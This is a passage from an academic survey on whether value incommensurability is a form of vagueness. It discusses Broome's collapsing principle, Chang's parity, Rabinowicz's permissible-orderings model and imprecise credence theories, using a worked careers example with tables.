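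In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Chang questions whether a suitable chain is always available. She points out that a small change to a career can introduce a new consideration, or make the career worse as a whole by upsetting how its parts fit together. So we cannot assume that every career belongs to a series of steadily better ones. The careers C(t) avoid this problem because they differ only in salary, and in the model a higher salary is always better.

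### The sharp edge of the soft zone

The collapsing principle also restricts soft zones. If it is vague whether C(t) is better than S, it must also be vague whether S is better than C(t), since otherwise the asymmetry would settle whether C(t) is better. But the zone still has a sharp line at the top, between the careers for which "this career is better than S" is true and those for which it is not true.

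Broome admits that he finds such a line hard to believe in and calls this consequence of the principle "paradoxical", but he accepts it as the lesser of two evils. At the edge of a soft zone, the sentence changes from true to neither true nor false, which is less abrupt than a change from true to false.

He tries to make the change more gradual by allowing degrees of truth that do not all lie on one scale. As the salary rises through the zone, "C(t) is better than S" becomes truer, and "S is better than C(t)" becomes less true. But neither sentence is truer than the other anywhere in the zone. If one were, a more general version of the collapsing principle would apply, under which x is better than y whenever "x is better than y" is in any way truer than "y is better than x".

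The general version prevents "C(t) is better than S" from becoming nearly true near the top of the zone. For example, C(9.49) beats S on every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 except those below about 0.4003. If that made "C(9.49) is better than S" nearly true and its reverse nearly false, the principle would imply that C(9.49) is simply better. If we measured truth by the proportion of weights on which a sentence holds, the principle would imply the same for every career that beats S on more than half of them.

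The general version also seems to rule out borderline cases of "definitely better". C(9.2) was such a case when the lowest admissible weight lay somewhere between 0.38 and 0.42. If that weight is 0.42, "C(9.2) is better than S" is true and its reverse is false. If it is 0.38, each sentence is neither true nor false. So the first sentence's status is never lower than the second's and is sometimes higher. This seems enough to make the first sentence "more true" in Broome's broad sense, in which case C(9.2) is better than S wherever in that range the lowest weight lies.

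In his 2004 book *Weighing Lives*, Broome acknowledges higher-order vagueness but leaves it out of his theory for simplicity. This omission makes no difference to C(7), which is incommensurate with S wherever the range begins between 0.38 and 0.42, but it removes the feature that makes C(9.2) difficult.

### A holiday in a borderline large country

Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, argues against the collapsing principle with an example. Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect, except that Alf has rhetorical skills that Beth lacks. Suppose it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, but definite that it does not make anyone a worse one. Then Beth is definitely not better than Alf, but it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth, which the principle rules out.

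Broome replied in 2009 that he saw no reason why the relevance of a feature could be indefinite, and that the example simply assumed it could. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* therefore gives an example in which it is clear which feature is relevant. Elson prefers to go on holiday to large countries, but how large they are makes no difference to him. Russia is much bigger than the USA, but this does not make it a better destination. China is clearly large, Ireland is clearly not, and France is supposed to be a borderline case. The three countries are equally good destinations in all other respects.

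1. It is false that Ireland is better than France, because Ireland is not large. It is not false that France is better than Ireland, because France may count as large. By the collapsing principle, France is better than Ireland. Given Elson's preferences, this requires France to be large.
2. It is false that France is better than China, because China is large. It is not false that China is better than France, because France may count as not large. By the collapsing principle, China is better than France. This requires France not to be large.
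3. France is therefore both large and not large, which is a contradiction.

Supervaluationism avoids the contradiction. If we draw the line for "large" to include France, France is as good as China and better than Ireland. If we draw it to exclude France, France is as good as Ireland and worse than China. France is therefore never worse than Ireland, but it is not definitely better.

Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, denies that the principle leads to a contradiction here. Perhaps being borderline large already makes France a slightly better destination than Ireland, in which case France need not be large to be better. But Gustafsson finds the principle implausible because of another example. Two prospective cavaliers are alike in every relevant way, except that the first is clearly not bald and the second is borderline bald. If baldness makes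 someone a worse cavalier, the second is clearly not better than the first, but it should be indeterminate whether the first is better than the second.

In his 2022 chapter, Broome accepts Elson's counterexample and defends it against Gustafsson. France is exactly as good as Ireland on any sharpening where France is not large, so France cannot be definitely better unless it is definitely large. Broome now thinks the collapsing principle is not true in every case, although it may well hold in common ones. He calls Elson's property "highly contrived" and says he does not know of a more natural property that works the same way.

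The careers model contains a less contrived example. C(9.5) ties with S at a weight of 0.4 and beats it at every other weight up to 0.6. So S is definitely not better than C(9.5), but C(9.5) is neither definitely better than S nor definitely not better. The careers themselves are not unusual, though this happens at only one salary at each end of the zone, and only because the range of weights includes its end points.

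### A weaker principle

In all these examples, the alternative to being better is being equally good. *Vagueness, Incomparability, and the Collapsing Principle* (Carlson 2013) and *A More Plausible Collapsing Principle* (Andersson and Herlitz 2018) both point out that a weaker principle would allow for this. According to the weaker principle, if y is definitely not better than x, but it is not definite that x is not better than y, then x is definitely either better than y or equally good. This is true of France and Ireland, and of C(9.5) and S.

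The weaker principle still rules out a hard zone with vague edges. Suppose again that C(9.2) is at the upper edge of such a zone and C(7) is well inside it. The principle implies that C(9.2) is definitely either better than S or equal to it. But if C(9.2) were equal to S on some sharpening, C(7) would be worse than S on that sharpening, because C(7) is worse than C(9.2). This is impossible, since anything in the hard zone is definitely not worse than S. C(9.2) is therefore better than S on every sharpening, so the edge is not vague.

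Broome does not use this argument, because he finds nothing attractive in the weaker principle in its own right and thinks someone who has given up the original has no reason to keep the weaker one. Andersson and Herlitz think the weaker principle is at least as intuitive as the original. Andersson's earlier defence of the original, *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* (2015), answers most objections to it but concludes that the debate will reach a stalemate unless someone finds a better argument for the principle. Garcia and Werkmaster (2024) have since developed a different kind of objection, based on more unusual comparisons.

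Elson rejects the principle but agrees with Broome that incommensurateness is vagueness. Elson's later paper *Incommensurability as vagueness* defends this view by arguing that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of incommensurate options.

### Gradation within the zone

Broome's 2022 chapter relies mainly on a different argument. C(6) and C(9) are both incommensurate with S, but C(9) seems closer to being better than S. Vagueness can explain this. C(6) beats S on weights above about 0.56, and C(9) beats it on weights above about 0.42, so C(9) beats S on every weight where C(6) does, and on others too. Broome says this makes C(9) "better than S" to a greater degree. In 1997 he thought this method of ranking always worked, but he has since accepted that some properties have degrees for other reasons. Some definitely red things are redder than others, for example, but not because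 "red" is vague.

In a hard zone, C(6) and C(9) have the same status, because both are definitely not better than S. This status doesn't explain why C(9) seems closer to being better. Broome concludes that this is evidence against hard incommensurateness, but not conclusive evidence, because its defenders might explain the difference in another way. For example, they could measure the pay rise needed to make each career definitely better than S. If the zone ends at 9.5, C(9) needs half a point and C(6) needs three and a half. Broome's stronger reason for preferring soft incommensurateness is that it accounts better for repeated choices like those he imagines for a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's.

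The argument from gradation does not require "better than S" and "worse than S" to have exactly the same borderline careers. Broome distinguishes three possibilities: the two groups of borderline careers may be the same, partly overlap, or have a gap between them. Only a gap creates a hard zone. In the careers model, the two groups are the same apart from the ties at the end points.

### The sharp edge without the principle

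Giving up the collapsing principle does not by itself remove the sharp edge that Broome called paradoxical. In the careers model, the edge is at 9.5 because the lowest admissible weight is 0.4, and calculating it does not require the principle. Any supervaluationist who fixes one exact set of sharpenings gets a sharp edge.

Without the general version of the principle, the edge no longer has to be sharp, and C(9.2) can again be a borderline case of "definitely better". Even the weaker principle allows this. For each exact range we might choose, if S is definitely not better than a secure career, that career is definitely better than S or equal to it. So the principle can be true however we fix the range, even though the edge is in a different place each time.

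So Broome could now allow the soft zone to have vague edges. But his 2022 chapter still describes a vague property as a single set of sharpenings, which leaves the edges as sharp as before.

### Vagueness about which preferences are permissible

*Incommensurability and Vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) defends hard zones with vague edges, using an example that Broome discussed in *Weighing Lives*. Many people think that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, at least if that person's life would be neither miserable nor extremely good. Suppose this holds for a range of levels of wellbeing. The world with the extra person cannot be exactly as good as the world without them at every level in the range, because it is better for the same person to have a higher level than a lower one. Someone who accepts the range must therefore say the two worlds are incommensurate.

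Let A be the original world, and let C be the same world with an extra person whose wellbeing is at the vague upper edge of the range. C is definitely not worse than A, but it is unclear whether C is better. The example resembles Alf and Beth's, except that the alternative to "better" is "incommensurate" instead of "equally good". If Rabinowicz describes the case correctly, it is a counterexample to both the weaker principle and the original. Broome could reply, as he did to Carlson, that the example assumes a kind of indeterminacy he denies.

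Rabinowicz therefore builds a model to show that the combination is coherent. It starts from the idea that one thing is better than another if we ought to prefer it. For some pairs, we may prefer either one, and Rabinowicz calls these pairs "on a par", Chang's term. The model contains a class of permissible preference orderings. One thing is better than another if it ranks higher in every ordering in the class, and two things are on a par if each ranks higher in some ordering.

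This resembles supervaluationism, except that when permissible orderings disagree about which of two things is preferable, it is false, rather than indeterminate, that either is better. This is hard incommensurateness. Vagueness arises only when it is unclear which orderings are permissible. The class of permissible orderings then has several sharpenings, and a relation definitely holds between two things if it holds on every sharpening.

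The small case that Rabinowicz works out needs a third world, B, where the extra person's wellbeing is lower and well inside the neutral range. C is definitely better than B, so every permissible ordering puts C above B. We can sharpen the class of permissible orderings in two ways, one narrow and one wide.

| Ordering, from best to worst | In the narrow class | In the wide class |
|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | yes | yes |
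| C, B, A | yes | yes |
| C, then A and B tied | yes | yes |
| A and C tied, then B | no | yes |
| A, C, B | no | yes |

The first two orderings are in both classes and disagree about A and B, so A and B are definitely on a par. On the narrow class, C is better than A because it ranks higher in every ordering. On the wide class, the last ordering puts A above C, so A and C are on a par. It is therefore vague whether C is better than A or on a par with it, although A is definitely not better than C. The zone that contains B is hard, but its boundary is vague, and C lies at that boundary.

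The same result holds for the careers if we treat the weights as permissible ways of forming a preference. Suppose it is unclear whether the permissible weights run from 0.42 to 0.6 or from 0.38 to 0.6.

| Career | Weights from 0.42 to 0.6 | Weights from 0.38 to 0.6 | Compared with S |
|---|---|---|---|
| C(5) | worse | worse | definitely worse |
| C(7) | on a par | on a par | definitely on a par |
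| C(9.2) | better | on a par | vague whether better or on a par |
| C(11) | better | better | definitely better |

On each of these ranges, "better" leaves a hard zone between the careers that are better than S and those that are worse. Broome argued that the sharpenings of a vague comparative cannot all leave such a zone. But his argument assumed that whenever it is vague whether C(t) is better than S, it is also vague whether S is better than C(t), which he derived from the collapsing principle. Without that principle, Rabinowicz's model is consistent.

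The model can also explain why Exe should get the suburb in Broome's Canberra story, without assuming that Exe is the greater Australian. If Exe and Wye are related as C(9.2) and S are, it is definitely permissible to prefer Exe, but not definitely permissible to prefer Wye.

Fine's layered model has the same mathematical structure as Rabinowicz's, with weights, ranges of weights and sets of ranges. Fine uses a range to represent vagueness about the correct weight, and a set of ranges to represent vagueness about which weights are admissible. Rabinowicz uses a range to represent permissible disagreement, so vagueness begins only with the set of ranges. This lets him give a hard zone a vague edge. But he still has to decide which ranges belong to the set, and an exact set puts a sharp boundary around the vagueness, as Fine's precise top layer did. Rabinowicz does not show how to avoid that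 boundary.

### Chang's objections to vagueness

Chang's view is close to the one Rabinowicz models, but she treats "on a par" as a basic relation instead of defining it through permissible preferences. On her view, C(7) and S are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Her main argument starts with a clear comparison and changes one side in small steps. C(11) is better than S, so the two are comparable. If a small pay cut never makes a comparable pair incomparable, C(7) must be comparable with S too. The small-improvement argument suggests that none of the three familiar relations holds between C(7) and S, so there must be a fourth.

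In her 2022 chapter, Chang gives two reasons why vagueness cannot explain these cases. The first is that arbitrary stipulation can resolve vague cases but not these. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can draw a line, and no question remains. But if we stipulate that a career in banking is better than one in interior design, it remains an open question how the careers compare. Chang calls this "resolutional remainder". High stakes and anxiety don't explain it, because the same happens when a teacher stipulates which of two children's finger paintings is more beautiful.

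A supervaluationist can reply that the difference lies in why we ask these questions. Someone who asks which career is better usually wants to know which to choose, and a new definition of "better" does not answer that. A new definition of "bald" usually leaves no further question open. Chang thinks that anyone who says normative vagueness resists stipulation has changed what "vagueness" means, and that vagueness then no longer explains why the cases are hard.

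Chang's second reason is that a person may reasonably choose interior design over banking and then choose a slightly worse banking job over interior design. If "better" is merely vague, at least one of these choices is a mistake, because on every sharpening one of them picks the worse option. Chang thinks that changing direction in this way can be perfectly rational, even though the person ends up with a worse banking job than the one they first turned down.

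Chang does not deny that "better" can be vague. She thinks vagueness arises most plausibly when we have to draw a line through a series of similar things, such as when we add perfume drop by drop and a smell stops being disgusting at some point. This suggests that the middle of the zone differs from its edge. In the middle, comparing C(7) with S means comparing two very different careers, which is a case of parity. At the edge, finding the salary at which secure careers stop being on a par with S and become better means drawing a line through a series of similar careers, which may be a case of vagueness.

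### Flanigan and Halstead on sharp boundaries

Flanigan and Halstead (2018) argue that Broome and Chang have only moved the sharp boundary they wanted to avoid. Their example compares the creativity of a painter, Francis, and a musician, Kate. On Broome's 1997 account, there is an exact number of frescoes at which "Francis is more creative than Kate" changes from neither true nor false to true. On Chang's account, there is an exact number at which Francis stops being on a par with Kate and becomes more creative. These numbers seem just as hard to find as the one at which Francis would overtake Kate if there were no zone of indeterminacy or parity.

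Broome and Chang could say that the new boundaries are sharp but unknowable. Flanigan and Halstead reply that this would make Broome and Chang epistemicists about the edge of the zone, with no clear reason not to be epistemicists about the original comparison. Epistemicists consistently hold, at every order, that there is a sharp line and we cannot know exactly where it is, which Flanigan and Halstead count as an advantage of epistemicism. They also object to Broome's leaving out higher-order vagueness for simplicity, because a theorist could use the same excuse to leave out ordinary borderline cases.

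An epistemicist could believe in a hard zone with vague edges. The zone would have exact limits that we cannot know, and the collapsing principle would be trivial, because every sentence would be true or false. Flanigan and Halstead reject this view for two reasons. First, nobody could be uncertain whether two things in the zone were equally good, because the answer would always be no. Second, suppose Elton just barely counts as creative and Freddie just misses. If creative people are always more creative than uncreative people, Elton is more creative than Freddie. But their talents may be so different that the comparison looks like a typical hard case, so at least some pairs that seem to belong in the zone must have a ranking. The second reason assumes that whatever has a property has more of it than whatever lacks it, and they acknowledge that some theories of value reject this.

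They doubt that Chang can answer the charge about sharp boundaries. She could add a zone of "super-parity" between "better" and "on a par", but this seems unattractive, and the new zone would have edges too. Her 2022 chapter suggests the simpler answer that "on a par" is vague. In a note, she says that "comparable" can be vague only if at least one of the four relations, which include "on a par", is vague. Rabinowicz's model shows how this could work, with C(7) definitely on a par with S and C(9.2) at a vague edge.

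This answer weakens Chang's own argument for parity. The step from C(11) to C(7) relied on the claim that a small pay cut never turns a comparable pair into an incomparable one. The same reasoning would imply that a heap remains a heap however many grains we remove. If the boundary of "better than S" can be vague, so can the boundary of "comparable with S". Someone who thinks that C(7) and S are incomparable can then reject Chang's argument as we reject the one about the heap. Elson also argues that Chang's argument depends on vagueness. Chang replies that this requires "comparable" to be vague when "better", "worse" and "equally good" are not, which she finds implausible. Her reply does not help if those relations are vague too. Andersson objects that her claim about small changes already assumes that the two things are comparable, and Chang answers that she means the claim to hold only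 in certain cases.

Flanigan and Halstead think that supervaluationists are better placed, because logicians have developed supervaluationist models of higher-order vagueness. But they believe that supervaluationists must still accept a sharp and knowable boundary somewhere. This is a fair criticism of Broome's single set of sharpenings. It also applies to some extent to Fine's layers if they end in a precise one, although probably no one could know where that last boundary lies. It applies less to Keefe, who treats "admissible" as vague in the same way as "better", so epistemicists are not the only ones who can treat every order alike.

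## Replacing the sharp set with degrees

Whether 0.39 is admissible matters so much for C(9.7) because a sharpening counts either fully or not at all. Several authors have proposed more gradual alternatives, such as measuring how much of the set favours an option, or letting sharpenings belong to the set to different degrees. Much of this work is about degrees of belief, where the same difficulty arises.

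### The share of orderings that favour an option

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, argue that two things can be more or less close to having a ranking. They think that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius. Einstein and Chopin are also hard to compare, but Einstein is easier to favour here, because Chopin arguably lacked Bach's range. He is easier still to favour over Schumann, and he was plainly a greater genius than Salieri. Saying only that the first three pairs are incommensurate leaves out this progression.

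Hájek and Rabinowicz keep the rule from Rabinowicz's earlier model that A is better than B if A ranks higher in every permissible preference ordering. They measure how close A is to being better than B by the proportion of permissible orderings that rank A higher. If that proportion is close to but below 1, A is "almost better" than B.

There are infinitely many weights in the careers example, so we cannot count them. The easiest solution is to spread them evenly and compare the lengths of the intervals where each career beats S. C(t) beats S at weights above 5/(t + 3), which is about 0.417 for C(9). If the weights run from 0.4 to 0.6, C(9) beats S on 92% of that range and C(6) on 22%. This fits Broome's observation that C(9) seems closer than C(6) to being better than S.

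The share changes gradually as the range changes. C(9)'s share is 83% if the range begins at 0.38, 92% if it begins at 0.40, and 100% if it begins at 0.42. Admitting 0.39 lowers C(9.7)'s share only from 100% to 98%. Someone who treats 98% much like 100% has little reason to worry about whether 0.39 is admissible.

However, the percentages depend on which quantity we spread evenly. We could spread the weight on income, w, or either of two rates of exchange between income and adventure.

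| Quantity spread evenly | C(7)'s share | C(9)'s share |
|---|---|---|
| w, the weight on income | 50% | 92% |
| w/(1 − w), the points of adventure that one point of income makes up for | 60% | 94% |
| (1 − w)/w, the points of income that make up for one point of adventure | 40% | 88% |

These three descriptions are of the same trade-off, and nothing about the careers gives us a reason to prefer one. Yet C(7) is closer to being better than S on the second description and closer to being worse on the third. We have therefore replaced an arbitrary choice of end points with an arbitrary choice of description.

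In the general version of Hájek and Rabinowicz's model, more reasonable orderings can count for more. Suppose a weight of 0.5 counts the most, and the importance of the others falls steadily to zero at both ends of the range. C(9)'s share is then 99% if the range begins at 0.40 and 95% if it begins at 0.38. The exact end point matters less because the weights near it count for little.

Those who replace the sharp set with degrees choose how important each ordering is to fit our judgements about which things are better, and they accept that many measures of importance may fit equally well. Only the features that these measures share are supposed to matter. This is a sensible way to use a model, but it introduces a new set, the measures that fit well enough, whose boundary is no clearer than that of the admissible weights.

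The old boundary also remains, because Hájek and Rabinowicz still require unanimity for "better". On their view, we ought to prefer one item to another if it is better, but not if any permissible ordering ranks it lower. So the difference between 98% and 100% still determines whether we ought to prefer C(9.7) to S. They allow that the class of permissible orderings may be vague, but leave this vagueness out of their model. The boundary of "almost better" is less of a problem, since they can let "almost" be as vague as it is in ordinary speech.

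### Why a high share cannot replace unanimity

We could try to remove the old boundary by counting a high share as good enough for "better". But "almost better", unlike "better", is not transitive. Hájek and Rabinowicz show this with four options and three permissible orderings, each listed from best to worst:

| First ordering | Second ordering | Third ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
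| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |

Two of the three orderings rank option 2 above option 1, two rank 3 above 2, and two rank 4 above 3. But all three rank 1 above 4. More generally, with n options and n − 1 orderings, each option after the first can rank above the one before it in all but one ordering, while the last option ranks below the first in all of them. So whatever percentage below 100 we require, a series of steps that each meet it can lead to something definitely worse.

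Hájek and Rabinowicz use this result to answer an argument that Derek Parfit discussed. The argument begins with a population of people who have excellent lives and moves through a series of populations, each much larger than the last and only slightly worse off. Each step looks like an improvement, but the series ends with a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. If some of the steps are only almost improvements, the last population can be worse than the first.

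In the careers model, beating another career on a high share of the weights is a transitive relation, because each comparison between two careers divides the range of weights at one point at most. If one career beats a second on at least 90% of the weights, and the second beats a third on at least 90%, then the first beats the third on at least 90% too. This depends on the model having only two things to weigh, and real careers have more.

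Even with two, a high share causes problems when we combine sentences. With evenly spread weights from 0.4 to 0.6, "C(9) is better than S" holds on 92% of the weights, and "S is better than C(6)" holds on 78%. Both hold on only 69%. If a sentence is true when it holds on at least 75% of the weights, then each of these sentences is true but their conjunction is not.

List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, prove that unanimity is the only rule that avoids such problems, given some other conditions. They draw on the theory of judgment aggregation, which studies how a court or a committee can combine its members' verdicts on related questions. They treat sharpenings like the members of a committee, and look for a rule that takes us from truth on each sharpening to truth overall. The rule must meet five conditions:

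1. It gives a result for every possible combination of sharpenings, each of which makes every sentence either true or false and obeys classical logic.
2. Whatever follows logically from sentences that are true overall is also true overall.
3. If all the sharpenings agree about every sentence, the overall result is the same as theirs.
4. Whether a sentence is true overall depends only on which sharpenings make that sentence true.
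5. Every sharpening can make a difference to the overall result in at least one case.

Only the supervaluationist rule, truth on every sharpening, meets all five. The proof has four main steps when the number of sharpenings is finite:

1. By the fourth condition, we can describe the rule by listing the groups of sharpenings that are large enough, or important enough, to make a sentence true overall. Call these groups decisive. The logical connections between sentences ensure that the same groups are decisive for every sentence.
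2. If two groups are decisive, so are the sharpenings that they have in common. Let A be true on exactly the first group and B on exactly the second. Both sentences are true overall, so by the second condition "A and B" is too. But "A and B" is true only on the sharpenings that belong to both groups.
3. If we keep taking what decisive groups have in common, we reach a smallest decisive group. It cannot be empty, and a sentence is true overall exactly when it is true on every member of this group.
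4. A sharpening outside the smallest group would never make a difference. By the fifth condition, the group must therefore contain all the sharpenings.

A quota rule counts a sentence as true if it holds on at least some fixed percentage of the sharpenings. Such a rule can make two sentences true without making their conjunction true, because each can hold on 75% of the sharpenings while both hold together on only 50%. A high enough quota does prevent the true sentences from contradicting one another. For example, "A", "B" and "not both A and B" are inconsistent together, although any two of them are consistent. A quota above two thirds ensures that the three are never all true, since otherwise they would all have to hold on at least one sharpening. More generally, if the largest inconsistent set that becomes consistent when any one sentence is removed has k sentences, the quota must be above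 (k − 1)/k. The required quota therefore approaches 100% as k grows. Even then, some consequences of true sentences may fail to be true, and only a quota of 100% rules this out.

A simple majority works better when we can order the sharpenings so that, for each sentence, those that make it true all come before or all come after those that do not. Simple comparisons between careers have this structure. If the weights are evenly spread, majority rule gives the same results as the middle weight, 0.5, and the secure career becomes better than S at an income score of 7. But this puts a sharp boundary between "better" and "worse", and its position depends on the measure. If we evenly spread one of the two rates of exchange instead, the boundary is at about 6.6 or 7.4, depending on which rate we use.

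The five conditions support unanimity, but List and colleagues take the list of sharpenings as given. Their result makes it more important to get the list right, because under unanimity any sharpening on the list can prevent a sentence from being true. Without the fifth condition, we could ignore some sharpenings, because the first four are compatible with unanimity over any non-empty part of the list, such as the weights from 0.42 to 0.6 when the whole list begins at 0.38, and don't determine which part to use.

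The careers example has infinitely many weights, so there might be no smallest decisive group. List and colleagues prove that unanimity is still the only rule that meets all five conditions. Dropping the fifth allows new rules, such as counting a sentence as true if it is true on all but finitely many sharpenings. C(9.5) would then be better than S, because it wins at every weight except 0.4. The fifth condition excludes this rule because, under the rule, no single sharpening could ever change whether a sentence counts as true. When the weights form a continuous range, it is not obvious that a single one should be able to. But dropping the condition for this reason gains little, since the line stays at 9.5 and only C(9.5) changes sides.

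### Precise end points for degrees of belief

Orthodox Bayesians represent a person's confidence in a claim by a single number between 0 and 1, called a credence. This is often unrealistic. Rinard (2017), in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, gives the example of your confidence that you will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow, for which no number exact to a million decimal places seems right. A popular alternative represents a person by a set of probability functions, so that their confidence that they will find the clover is a range of numbers.

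Rinard objects that the ends of the range are just as arbitrary. The upper end might be 0.0001, 0.00009 or 0.000121, and nothing about you seems to make one of these correct. So a set with exact end points describes your state of mind inaccurately, for the same reason that a single number does.

Rinard thinks that replacing the set with degrees of truth does not help. If the claim that a number is greater than your level of confidence becomes truer as the number rises, there is an exact number at which it becomes completely true. The share of weights on which C(t) beats S also first reaches 100% at an exact point. If the range of weights begins at 0.4, that point is an income score of 9.5.

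Rinard traces these failures to the assumption that we can divide all cases into those where a claim is as true as it could be and those where it is not. Adding categories in between does not remove this division. She concludes that we have to reject the assumption to avoid all sharp lines.

A supervaluationist might reply that "as true as possible" has borderline cases too. Rinard answers that a borderline case could be truer than it is, so it is definitely not as true as possible. She compares this with Broome's argument for the collapsing principle, which many philosophers now reject. But a case can fall short of a standard without definitely falling short of it, as Dorr pointed out about being definite at every order. Rinard's reply requires that borderline cases definitely fall short, which a supervaluationist can dispute.

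If Rinard is right, accuracy and specificity conflict. Saying that you disbelieve you will find the clover may be accurate, but it does not distinguish mild doubt from near certainty that you won't. An exact range is more specific, but inaccurate. She therefore suggests a more modest use of ranges, in which a range is accurate if your confidence lies somewhere within it, and nothing is implied about the particular numbers inside. Many ranges can then be accurate at once, such as 0 to 0.8 and 0 to 0.5 for the clover. But there is no narrowest accurate range, because its upper end would be a sharp boundary.

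We can describe the careers in the same way. Suppose we say only that all the admissible weights lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Then C(14) is definitely better than S, because it is better at every weight above about 0.294. If it is also accurate to say that the weights lie between 0.35 and 0.65, we can add that C(12) is definitely better than S. Neither description settles whether C(9.7) is definitely better than S or implies that the two are incommensurate. The numbers 0.3 and 0.35 are exact, but that matters little, because nobody claims that they mark the boundary of the admissible set.

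The drawback of the full theory is that it requires a non-classical logic, because if every range were either accurate or not, we could find the point at which narrower ranges stop being accurate. Rinard leaves developing such a logic to others. People who keep classical logic can still use wide ranges in her way, as safe but incomplete descriptions, but they cannot use them to decide a case such as C(9.7).

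### "Credence" as a vague word

In *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, Mahtani keeps the orthodox view that everyone has an exact credence, but treats the word "credence" as vague. For example, if someone insisted on a number for your credence that Mahtani's neighbour has a tin of sardines in her cupboard, you might say 0.352, but you could just as easily say 0.353.

Your resting heart rate is similar. It is how fast your heart would beat if you were resting, but that depends on whether you are lying in a cool room or sitting in a warm one. It would be strange to say you have none, since it is certainly above 20 beats a minute and below 200. Mahtani says that you have one, but that it is vague which rate it is. On each sharpening of "resting heart rate", you have exactly one rate, and on each sharpening of "credence", you have exactly one credence about the sardines.

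This has an advantage when we compare two people. A sharpening of "credence" covers everyone at once, so on each sharpening either one person is more confident than the other or they are equally confident. If a separate set of probability functions represents each person, we need a further rule for when one is more confident than the other, such as comparing the tops of their ranges, comparing the bottoms, or requiring that the ranges not overlap.

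Mahtani follows Keefe in dealing with higher-order vagueness by treating "admissible" as vague and using further vague languages to describe that vagueness. Those who represent people by sets of probability functions have two responses, and Mahtani criticises both. They could say that it is vague which functions belong to the set, but they would then need one theory for the original problem and another for the vagueness, when supervaluationism could deal with both. Alternatively, they could replace the set with a set of sets, then with a set of sets of sets, and so on. But they gave up single functions because these were too precise, so they should give up each later model for the same reason and would never reach one they could accept. Supervaluationists need not reject their first account, because they can regard it as correct but stated in vague words.

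The first of these criticisms is weaker when applied to values. Rabinowicz's model, with its vague class of permissible orderings, also uses two explanations. But if people may reasonably differ about how much income matters, and it is unclear how far they may differ, there are two things to explain.

Mahtani's proposal has an advantage over measures and degrees because it does not put a sharp line anywhere in particular. But like Keefe's, it does not help us decide whether 0.39 is admissible.

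### Degrees of membership

In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) holds that vague confidence is often the reasonable response to vague evidence. Suppose an urn contains 100 balls. Exactly 30 are black, and the rest are red or blue in an unknown mixture. Your confidence that a ball drawn at random is blue might reasonably cover the range from 0 to 0.7. If you know only that *about* 30 are black, the range should not end at 0.7 or any other exact number.

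Lyon therefore uses fuzzy sets, in which membership can take any degree from 0 to 1. To represent his confidence that it will rain, he draws a curve that is highest at 0.8 and falls gradually on both sides. The height of the curve at each number is that number's degree of membership. He admits that this curve is also too precise, because one of the two numbers that determine its shape is 6 and he has no reason to prefer 6 to 6.1. But he thinks the curve represents his confidence better than a single number or a range with sharp boundaries.

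We can also let weights on income belong to the admissible set to different degrees. Suppose that weights from 0.42 to 0.6 belong fully, those below 0.38 do not belong at all, and membership rises steadily in between. A weight of 0.39 then belongs to degree 0.25. We can define the degree to which C(t) is definitely better than S as 1 minus the highest degree of membership among the weights at which C(t) does not win.

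| Career | Highest weight at which it fails to beat S | Membership of that weight | Degree to which it is definitely better |
|---|---|---|---|
| C(9) | 0.417 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| C(9.2) | 0.410 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| C(9.5) | 0.400 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C(10) | 0.385 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| C(10.2) | 0.379 | 0 | 1 |

Exact lines remain at income scores of about 8.9, where the degree first rises above 0, and 10.2, where it reaches 1. But the degree changes only slightly near either line, so an error about their position makes little difference. The difficulty returns when we need a yes-or-no answer. If we require a degree above 0.5, the secure career becomes definitely better above an income score of 9.5, and we have to explain why we chose 0.5 as the threshold.

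We also can't avoid the lines by giving every weight some degree of membership, as Lyon's curve for rain does for every number strictly between 0 and 1. If we then required agreement among all the weights with any membership, we would have little more than Sen's dominance ordering. Lyon models a person's confidence with the whole curve, described by its location and spread, rather than with the set of numbers that have some membership.

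Lyon tested whether the spread contains useful information. For each of 30 events, including political developments, album sales and the Academy Awards, 350 people gave a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess. Lyon then compared the ordinary average of the best guesses with a weighted average, in which each person's weight was proportional to 1 minus the width of their range, so people with narrower ranges counted more. For example, suppose Ann's best guess is 0.8 with a range of 0.7 to 0.9, and Bob's is 0.5 with a range of 0.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average is 0.65, but Ann counts twice as much as Bob in the weighted average, which is 0.70.

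The weighted average was more accurate, by an average of 4.0% in absolute error and 7.6% on the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. When Lyon used the midpoints of the ranges instead of the best guesses, the improvements fell to 2.6% and 4.8%. This suggests that people's best guesses and ranges each contain information the other lacks.

The experiment did not test fuzzy sets, because nobody drew a curve. But it gives some support to ordinary ranges, even though their end points are arbitrary. If Ann had said 0.71 to 0.89, her influence would have risen only from 0.80 to 0.82, and the group's forecast would hardly have changed. Small errors in the end points matter much less in an average than under a unanimity rule, where a single extra weight can change the answer.

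### Larger sets for more important decisions

Brian Hill uses a series of sets, each containing the one before. In *Confidence and decision* (2013), he describes a governor deciding whether to allow a factory near farmland. Experts disagree somewhat about the probability that its fumes will reach the crops, but the governor accepts an estimate of at most one in 100,000 and approves the factory. After the project falls through, someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. The probability that its pollen will reach other crops is the same, but the possible gains and losses are a thousand times larger, so the governor hesitates to rely on the estimate.

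According to Hill, the governor need not have changed any beliefs. A more important decision requires more confidence in the beliefs behind it. The smallest set of probability functions represents everything the governor believes, however tentatively. Fewer claims are true on all the functions in a larger set, and the governor is more confident of those claims. Hill's "cautiousness coefficient" determines which set to use for a decision with given stakes.

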